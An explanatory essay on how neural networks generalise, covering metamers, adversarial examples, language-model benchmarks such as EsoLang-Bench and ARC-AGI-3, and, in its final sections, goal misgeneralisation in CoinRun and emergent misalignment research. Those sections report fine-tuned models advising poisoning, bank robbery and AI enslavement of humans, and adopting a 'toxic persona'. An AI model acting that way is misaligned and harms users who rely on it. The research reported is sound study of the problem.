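In all these experiments, people and networks looked at pictures that began as photographs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, worked in the opposite direction, creating pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph and then showing them to people. The method has five steps:

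1. Give the network a photograph, say of a dog, and record the activity of its units at one stage of processing.
2. Give it a picture of pure random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels of the noise little by little, without changing the network, until the activity at that stage is almost the same as for the photograph.
4. Check that the network puts the new picture in the same class as the photograph. It normally should, because each later stage depends only on the stages before it.
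5. Ask people which of 16 categories the new picture belongs to.

The researchers call the result a model metamer, after the metamers of colour science, which are physically different lights that look identical to people. Any useful classifier has to ignore some differences between pictures, such as where in the frame the dog is sitting. If a network ignored only differences that people also ignore, people would still see a dog in the metamer.

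People could recognise metamers from early stages. But for all ten standard image networks in the study, recognition declined from stage to stage, and by the last stages people were close to guessing. Many of the last-stage images looked like noise. The result was similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise to people.

The same problem appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, so neither training with labels nor reliance on texture explains it. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though never as easy as the original photographs.

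Whether other networks could recognise a metamer was a good predictor of whether people could. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. In support of this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that *ensemble metamers*, which are pictures matched to several networks at once, can look natural and recognisable even when matched at late stages.

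No camera would produce a metamer by accident, so metamers can't be used to estimate how often a network will fail on real photographs. But they are strong evidence that when a network outputs "dog", this doesn't imply that the picture contains anything a person would recognise as a dog. In the terms of Ilievski and colleagues, the network overgeneralises, because it is insensitive to differences that matter to people.

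### Useful patterns that people do not see

Adversarial examples are almost the reverse of metamers. Someone changes a photograph too slightly for people to notice, but the network's answer changes from "dog" to "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the network is responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had treated the changed answer as a malfunction. These patterns help to predict the label, but people can't make sense of them. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features because a tiny change to the picture can add or remove them.

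Their main experiment tests this. They slightly alter a photograph of a dog until a trained network outputs "cat", then label it "cat". They do the same with the other training photographs, using other classes. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They then train a new network on it and test that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should do very badly.

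*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, describes how the new network did well on ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In one version of the experiment, the visible content was actively misleading. If the researchers alter every picture of a dog and label it "cat", a network that learns from what people see will call dogs cats and fail on ordinary photographs. Even in this version, the new network learned enough from the invisible patterns to generalise.

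In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures were much less vulnerable to adversarial changes, but also less accurate on ordinary photographs. This suggests that networks normally get part of their accuracy from these features. Reliance on them would also explain why a change designed to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same features.

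Generalisation is hard to judge in this case. Using a pattern that predicts the label is correct by the standard of the training loss, but people reject the resulting answer because it relies on something they can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use these features themselves if they could recognise them. They might for some purposes. A doctor would welcome a reliable sign of a tumour that people can't see, but not one that a trace of noise could produce.

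The explanation probably doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some don't use predictive features and instead exploit blind spots of one particular network, which it calls adversarial bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes the original account but agrees that non-robust features look like meaningless noise to people.

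The philosophical paper mentions evidence that some adversarial changes can also affect human perception. *MAME* (2026), which uses people's responses to guide its search for metamers, cites experiments in which changes aimed at a network's high-level activity also shifted the category that people saw. It also found that people and networks agreed better on high-level features than on low-level ones. This is hard to reconcile with the unrecognisable late-stage metamers that Feather and colleagues found, unless the difference comes from the methods. Feather and colleagues started from noise and did not use people's responses to guide the search.

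### Learning which things belong together

Researchers have also tried to make networks more human-like by training them on human judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that networks capture similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard network represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits, probably because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

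Their training data came from a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. An existing collection contained 4.7 million such responses from 12,340 people, but only for 1,854 pictures. To cover more pictures, the researchers adjusted a large network until the similarities it computed between pictures matched these responses, including how uncertain people were. They then used this network to label 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the labels.

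The researchers collected new human judgements to test the result. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36–57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After fine-tuning, this rose to 66–69%. Individual people agreed with each other 62% of the time, so the networks matched the majority answer more often than one person matched another. The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like, as they tended to be less certain about the sets that people took longer to judge.

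The training also improved out-of-distribution accuracy. On four tests in which the training and test pictures show different subgroups of the same class, such as different breeds of dog, every kind of network improved. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains were comparable to those of methods designed to improve robustness. When the networks learned from only one labelled example of each class, 32 of 40 results improved.

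This is encouraging because the human judgements were about similarity and contained nothing about the test pictures. They seem to have taught the networks more about which differences matter. Some of the gain could also come from the teacher, a large network that may have passed on more than it learned from people.

Higher accuracy on these tests is also not evidence that a network's remaining errors are like people's. Some networks in the 2021 comparison were more accurate than people but failed on different pictures than people did. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgements vary between individuals and cultures and contain mistakes, which a network that copied them perfectly would also copy.

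## Language models on tasks unlike their training text

Geirhos and colleagues knew that salt-and-pepper noise was new to some of their networks because they had chosen the training pictures themselves. It is much harder to know whether an input is new to a large language model, a network that learns to continue text, usually from much of the public web and other data that its developer doesn't describe.

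### Several training sets, most of them hidden

A modern language model has more than one training distribution. It first learns to predict text (pretraining), then learns from sample instructions with good replies, and then from people's preferences between replies. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a particular stage. A request for code in an odd format may be ordinary for pretraining but unlike anything in the sample instructions. A model that fails on it may know enough programming but not follow the instruction, in which case training on more web text would be the wrong remedy.

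The plain definition still applies, but outsiders have no sample of the training distribution to compare with the test. In the dispute about CLIP and sketches, researchers could train their own copies on filtered public images, but nobody outside the company can do that with a closed language model.

Shashwat Goel (shash42), in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, argues that people often disagree about whether language models generalise because they use the word for different things. Statisticians originally used it to mean performing well on new samples from the same distribution. Models now cope with phrasings and misspellings that nobody has written before, so keeping the exact test questions out of the training data is no longer enough to test generalisation. A developer who has only a description of a benchmark can produce similar material and train on that. Goel would treat generalisation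 as a matter of degree, based on how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. This depends on how far the task is from the training data and how much training went into similar tasks. He applies the same idea to people, who adapt very well to changes in their physical surroundings because evolution had a long time to prepare them, but find new mathematics hard.

This seems right, and it would end some pointless arguments about whether a task is "really" OOD. But it doesn't give a way to measure the distance. Density and convex hulls were poor measures even for public image datasets. For language models, researchers mostly create unfamiliar versions of a task and compare performance on them with performance on a familiar version.

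### Changing the rules

The mildest form of novelty is a new question of a familiar type. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues that tested models on a well-known set of school mathematics problems and a new set free of leaked questions. Some models did up to 8% better on the well-known set, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But a model that does equally well on both has only generalised to more school problems.

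In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave language models eleven kinds of task, each in an ordinary version and a version with altered rules. One task was addition, with the altered version in number bases other than 10. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 but 42 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is 12 in base 9, so the 2 stays and the 1 carries. In another task, the altered version swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops on a chessboard. GPT-4 and the other models could do some of the altered tasks, but were consistently worse at them than at the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures tied to the usual rules.

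People are also slower and make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, so a gap in a model's performance between the two doesn't by itself prove that the model is reciting. The models tested were also from 2023.

For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The task was to transform strings of letters step by step. One operation moves each letter a fixed distance through the alphabet, and another moves the letters along the string. With a distance of 13, ABCD becomes NOPQ, and moving the letters one place to the left then gives OPQN. The models wrote out the intermediate steps, as larger models do when they reason. They did very well on familiar combinations of operations, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed the combination, the length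 or the format. Sometimes the written steps looked sensible but the final answer was wrong. A little fine-tuning on the new cases restored much of the lost accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were matching patterns in their data rather than reasoning.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought AI Reasoning a Mirage?* (2025) that a tiny model trained on letter shifts reveals little about a large one that reasons in ordinary language. He also argued that models' reasoning should be compared with how people actually reason, not with an ideal. The first objection is more serious, because the study's models could not learn anything general from other subjects. But the study has the control that research on commercial models lacks, and it is good evidence that written reasoning steps don't by themselves make a network generalise.

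### Eighty problems in five strange languages

Sharma and Chopra took unfamiliar tasks for full-sized models from esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. The program `++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.` prints the letter A. It sets the first cell to 8, adds 8 to the second cell eight times, adds 1 to make 65, and prints the character with that number. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions.

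EsoLang-Bench, released in March 2026, has 80 problems that a programmer could solve in any of the esoteric languages it covers, from adding two numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes all six tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2%, although each prompt included the language's documentation. Nearly all the problems they solved came from the easiest quarter.

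Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Examples had helped more in an earlier study of other rare languages, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*. Sharma and Chopra report that examples in that study raised accuracy in the language Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, probably because Pyth resembles Python. An abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model has already learned and don't enable "genuine learning".

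Sharma and Chopra can't see the training data of closed models, so they estimate how unfamiliar a programming language is from its number of public code repositories. Python has 684,596 on GitHub, Brainfuck has 2,028 and Shakespeare has 11. But the rare languages they test are also awkward by design, and a good Python programmer would struggle with Brainfuck too. The fall from 100% to 11% therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

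### The same model with a workbench

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on four of the five languages as agents, which could take actions such as editing files and running programs. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in one session, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run its code any number of times. It could submit up to three answers per problem, and each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed.

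The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting in the two studies, and adds Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Language | Public repositories | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Haiku 4.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

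The low scores in the first study did not measure a fixed limit of the model. (An earlier trial with tools, reported on the EsoLang-Bench website, had reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck.) Rarity also does not explain which languages are hard. Whitespace has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck, yet Haiku solved 65 of the Whitespace problems and 4 of the Brainfuck ones.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, and debugged the Python, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. A Python program can name a memory cell and reuse a routine for division, whereas someone writing Brainfuck has to keep track of all this separately.

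When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. GPT-5.4 still did far better than in the earlier study, where it solved 5 with at most five attempts and feedback. Both the freedom to experiment and the use of Python seem to have helped. Whitespace and Shakespeare scores hardly changed under the ban.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. The table shows the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

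| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and a library of Python routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advising the agents to write a generator and build reusable parts hardly helped them. The library helped two of the three agents greatly, even though it contained no solutions to the problems, so those two could evidently use such code but not write it themselves. Haiku, the third agent, could do neither. Sharma and colleagues found that letting weak agents run their code more often didn't help them either.

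These results count against the claim that models can't learn a new language from its documentation and some practice, at least for the best models. But they also fit a less impressive explanation, that the agent turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one its training prepared it for. People do this too, and a human programmer with 80 Brainfuck problems to solve would probably soon start using Python.

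### What tools add to a fixed model

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that there will always be some inputs a model can't answer within a tolerated error, even after any practical adjustment of its parameters. Some of these inputs need information that isn't in the parameters or in any new data, such as yesterday's news or a private document. Others need exact computation, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers. They argue that tools matter because searching, running a calculator or asking a person lets a model answer inputs that depend on what those resources can supply.

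Wang and colleagues admit that this last step is true by definition. The claim about missing information is also hard to dispute. The claim about computation is weaker, since it rests on experiments in which networks failed at long exact calculations and on theory that only suggests why they failed. Later models may do better. Wang and colleagues answer seven objections and concede two, one of them only partly. They accept that tools bring new failures, such as retrieving the wrong document, and that, contrary to their earlier claim, systems with tools don't make better training redundant.

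Their definition of an agentic system is stricter than usual. The system has to diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose among several responses (including an update to its own parameters), use an outside resource, and check the result. The coding agents above worked with fixed parameters, so they don't seem to qualify. Even so, GPT-5.4's score on the same problems went from nearly zero to nearly perfect, so a claim about how well the model generalises is incomplete without a description of the resources it had.

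### Games without instructions

The best-known tests of novelty are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. Some ordinary people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a given person may not be able to solve them all. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

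ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the current version, ARC-AGI-3, as hundreds of handmade games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must learn by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with a human baseline. An agent scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

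According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level. This excludes people who gave up, so the human standard is a little higher than it sounds. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much weight, since one early choice could decide whether the lowest number of actions was still possible.

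Models play under two conditions. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it can use its developer's own features for keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's list with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the results of December 4. (ARC Prize's list doesn't name the condition for Claude Fable 5.2, but the score is clearly not the standard one.)

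| Model | Standard | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

When the test came out in March, the best verified score was 0.51%. In July the best was GPT-5.6's 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%, as The Decoder reported. Some of the rise may come from practice. Players and programs have submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games, and a developer could easily commission similar ones, as Goel describes. The scored games are not fully public, but they are the same kind of game.

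Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of existing models also rose without further training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of the two memory features on GPT-5.6. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because they reran the games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result.

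GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the memory features, and about half as many on average. It tracked objects and plans in a compact notation that it invented for the games. The result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that models would keep needing more exploration than people even once they could solve the games.

Success on one kind of new puzzle doesn't guarantee success on another. In the November list, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and several others show a similar gap. ARC Prize points out that its games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite endings. The benchmark's next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

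### Proofs that were in no training text

Mathematics already provides some evidence about whether language models can produce new ideas. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). A rotation of ordinary space always leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether something similar is true in a Hilbert space, here a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions: whether every bounded linear operator, the counterpart of a matrix, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. Mathematicians had worked on this for decades. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

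3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and better methods had reduced this to roughly 1.3ⁿ. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as cⁿ, for some c above 1, whatever the method. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, recounts how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

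No model could have recalled these answers, because nobody had written them down. For 3-SAT, the training text was even misleading, since many papers had assumed that the hypothesis was true. Faisal mentions another such result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, and OpenAI mentions GPT-5.6's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open question about networks of points and lines.

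The proofs don't show how the models found them. A new theorem can come from a new combination of known techniques, and each step of its proof may resemble training text. Most human proofs also combine familiar steps, so this doesn't make the results less original. But the models may have reached them through a long series of small generalisations, each only slightly beyond the training text.

A computer can check a formal proof mechanically, so a system needs only one correct proof among many attempts. Models can now write formal proofs quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a model formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be checked mechanically.

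We also rarely learn how often models fail. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study in which Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures from a database of open problems. It addressed 13, five with solutions that seemed to be new and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature. Models have improved a great deal since, but those eight cases show that the training text may already contain solutions to problems a database lists as open.

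### Work without an answer key

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

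In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may explain some of the other failings, because a model that can't tell a good report from a mediocre one can't tell when its first attempt needs more work. When the task is to write a proof, a proof checker can reject a faulty first attempt.

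Models can still produce new ideas, as the proofs of the same autumn show. Epoch's tasks are not obviously further from the training text than the invariant subspace problem, since the web is full of reports and data analysis. The main difference is that Epoch's tasks have no definite answer. The work is judged by what experienced colleagues want, much of which is probably not written down anywhere.

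### Familiarity, method or experience

One interpretation of these results is that broad training has made most tasks familiar. The web contains Brainfuck manuals, puzzle games and nearly every technique in published mathematics, and developers add training material wherever a benchmark exposes a weakness. A task that looks new may therefore be similar to several known ones, and the agents that wrote Python instead of Brainfuck explicitly turned a less familiar task into a more familiar one.

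Nobody can rule out training coverage as the explanation without seeing the training data, but coverage alone explains the differences between models poorly. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and GPT-5.4 score within two points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of ordinary programming. As agents on the esoteric languages in EsoLang-Bench, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in the same month that EsoLang-Bench came out, probably too early to have trained on its problems. Some puzzles also don't seem to need broad training. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2.

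Perhaps the best models have instead learned a general method of trying something, writing down a provisional rule, testing it and revising it. The same behaviour appears in the programming sessions and the ARC games, which have little else in common. It would also explain why written advice helped the weaker agents so little, since such a method is a skill that can't be taught in a paragraph. The method should work best where feedback is quick and clear, as it is from an interpreter or a game, and Epoch's results are consistent with that.

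Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. On this view, a model can score superbly on tasks developers have trained it hard for and still disappoint in an office, as Epoch's did.

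The ARC games are the best evidence against him, because a model mastered something new in fewer actions than the typical successful human player. But the model had already trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while the player had only the experience of an ordinary life. The best models now learn more from few examples than people do if we count only experience of the new game. People are still far ahead if we also count everything before it, unless we follow Goel and include the evolution that shaped them.

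## Experiments in which training spreads in ways nobody intended

A model that writes a mediocre report has failed to do what people wanted. In other experiments, a network stays competent on new inputs but does something its designers did not want. This is easiest to see in a video game, where anyone can watch where the player goes.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play it by trial and error from pixels. A program generated many different levels, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

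For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places the player could reach. The network still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the full reward in training, and the network had learned something like "go right".

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure of capability, in which the player dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction exact, they test whether a player's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed habit with no goal. If the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better, the player has kept its skill but not the intended goal. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a player was pursuing a goal. It was above 99.9% for a player that walked reliably to where the goal used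 to be, and about 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so in CoinRun the researchers judged by watching.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. The varied layouts had not helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that placing the coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough. Networks trained this way also went for coins in the other four fifths. More variety was needed in a maze game where the player had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and networks kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

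Another approach is to let the network keep learning in the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network did this without rewards and went for the coin. It had the advantage of seeing levels in which the coin was not at the right-hand end.

Even in a simple game, it can be hard to say which goal a network has learned. The CoinRun system had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, and a coin's presence did not noticeably change them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic predicted the most reward.

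The intended goal can also be unclear. In another maze, the researchers trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training levels gave no evidence of which.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code had made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they had collected 6,000 examples of a simple programming request, such as one for a function that copies a file, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these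 examples, and it learned to write insecure code, as expected.

The researchers then asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well it matched human values, at 40. These scores prompted them to try harmless questions on other subjects. The model wrote in some answers that AIs should enslave humans. It also suggested expired medication as a cure for boredom, and poisoned muffins to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

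The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for code. It also appeared in several open models. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, team member Evans reported a considerably stronger effect in GPT-4.1. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

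In one control, training on secure code for the same requests produced no misalignment. In another, the replies still contained insecure code, but the user had asked for it and given a reason, such as teaching a class, and Evans reports basically no misalignment there either. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and it mattered whether the code would harm a user who hadn't asked for it.

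The model trained on insecure code also differed from a jailbroken model, which complies with harmful requests. It still refused most such requests, including one for a napalm recipe, but gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

Researchers who didn't know the results did not expect them, according to a survey Evans's team ran before publishing. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans citing this survey in reply to the many people who said afterwards that they would have expected all this. The behaviour therefore went against both what the designers intended and what specialists predicted, which are separate standards.

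### Old bird names and goblins

The training data don't have to be harmful. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about birds using archaic names. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), this gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona that extended well beyond bird names. The effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in another, Qwen3-8B. Another kind of training set contains facts that are each innocuous but together imply a certain persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known causes of emergent misalignment.

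Training on odd tastes can have a similar effect. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data expressing either aesthetic or scatological preferences. On the usual eight questions, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.52% after the scatological training. They compare these rates with the 4.01% that other researchers found after training on deliberately bad code.

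OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

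OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality also tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. It applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's own replies then became training data for later models, which probably spread the habit further. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

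### A simpler rule, or a different speaker

A model could have learned to write insecure code and stayed the same in every other way, so the breadth of the change needs explaining. One explanation is that a general trait is easier to learn than a narrow exception. Both "be malicious" and "be malicious when asked for code, and otherwise be helpful" fit the training examples, but the second rule needs an extra condition. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises a study in which the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on narrow training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that was better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the explanation, although a better solution could still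 exist.

Another explanation is that the training data serves as evidence about who is writing the model's replies. Suppose a model starts out with a 99.9% probability that the writer is well-meaning and a 0.1% probability that the writer is malicious, and that a malicious writer would hide a security flaw in half of all replies and a well-meaning one in 1%. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two, the odds are 2,500 to 999, or about five to two. If the user has asked for insecure code, both writers would supply it, so the odds don't change. Similarly, an archaic bird name is evidence of a 19th-century writer, who is much more likely to use it than a modern one.

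Evans tentatively explains the result in similar terms, though training doesn't literally calculate these odds. Insecure code is improbable for a well-meaning assistant, so each training step can lower the loss by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Every example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the data counteracts this. In his team's experiments, misaligned answers did increase gradually, along with the insecure code.

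These two explanations are compatible. The evidence about the speaker would explain which trait the model acquires, and simplicity would explain why the trait isn't confined to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, the model included robbing a bank among its ideas for making money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or another character.

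They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into features, as Suresh and colleagues did with misspelled text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment and is not just a by-product.

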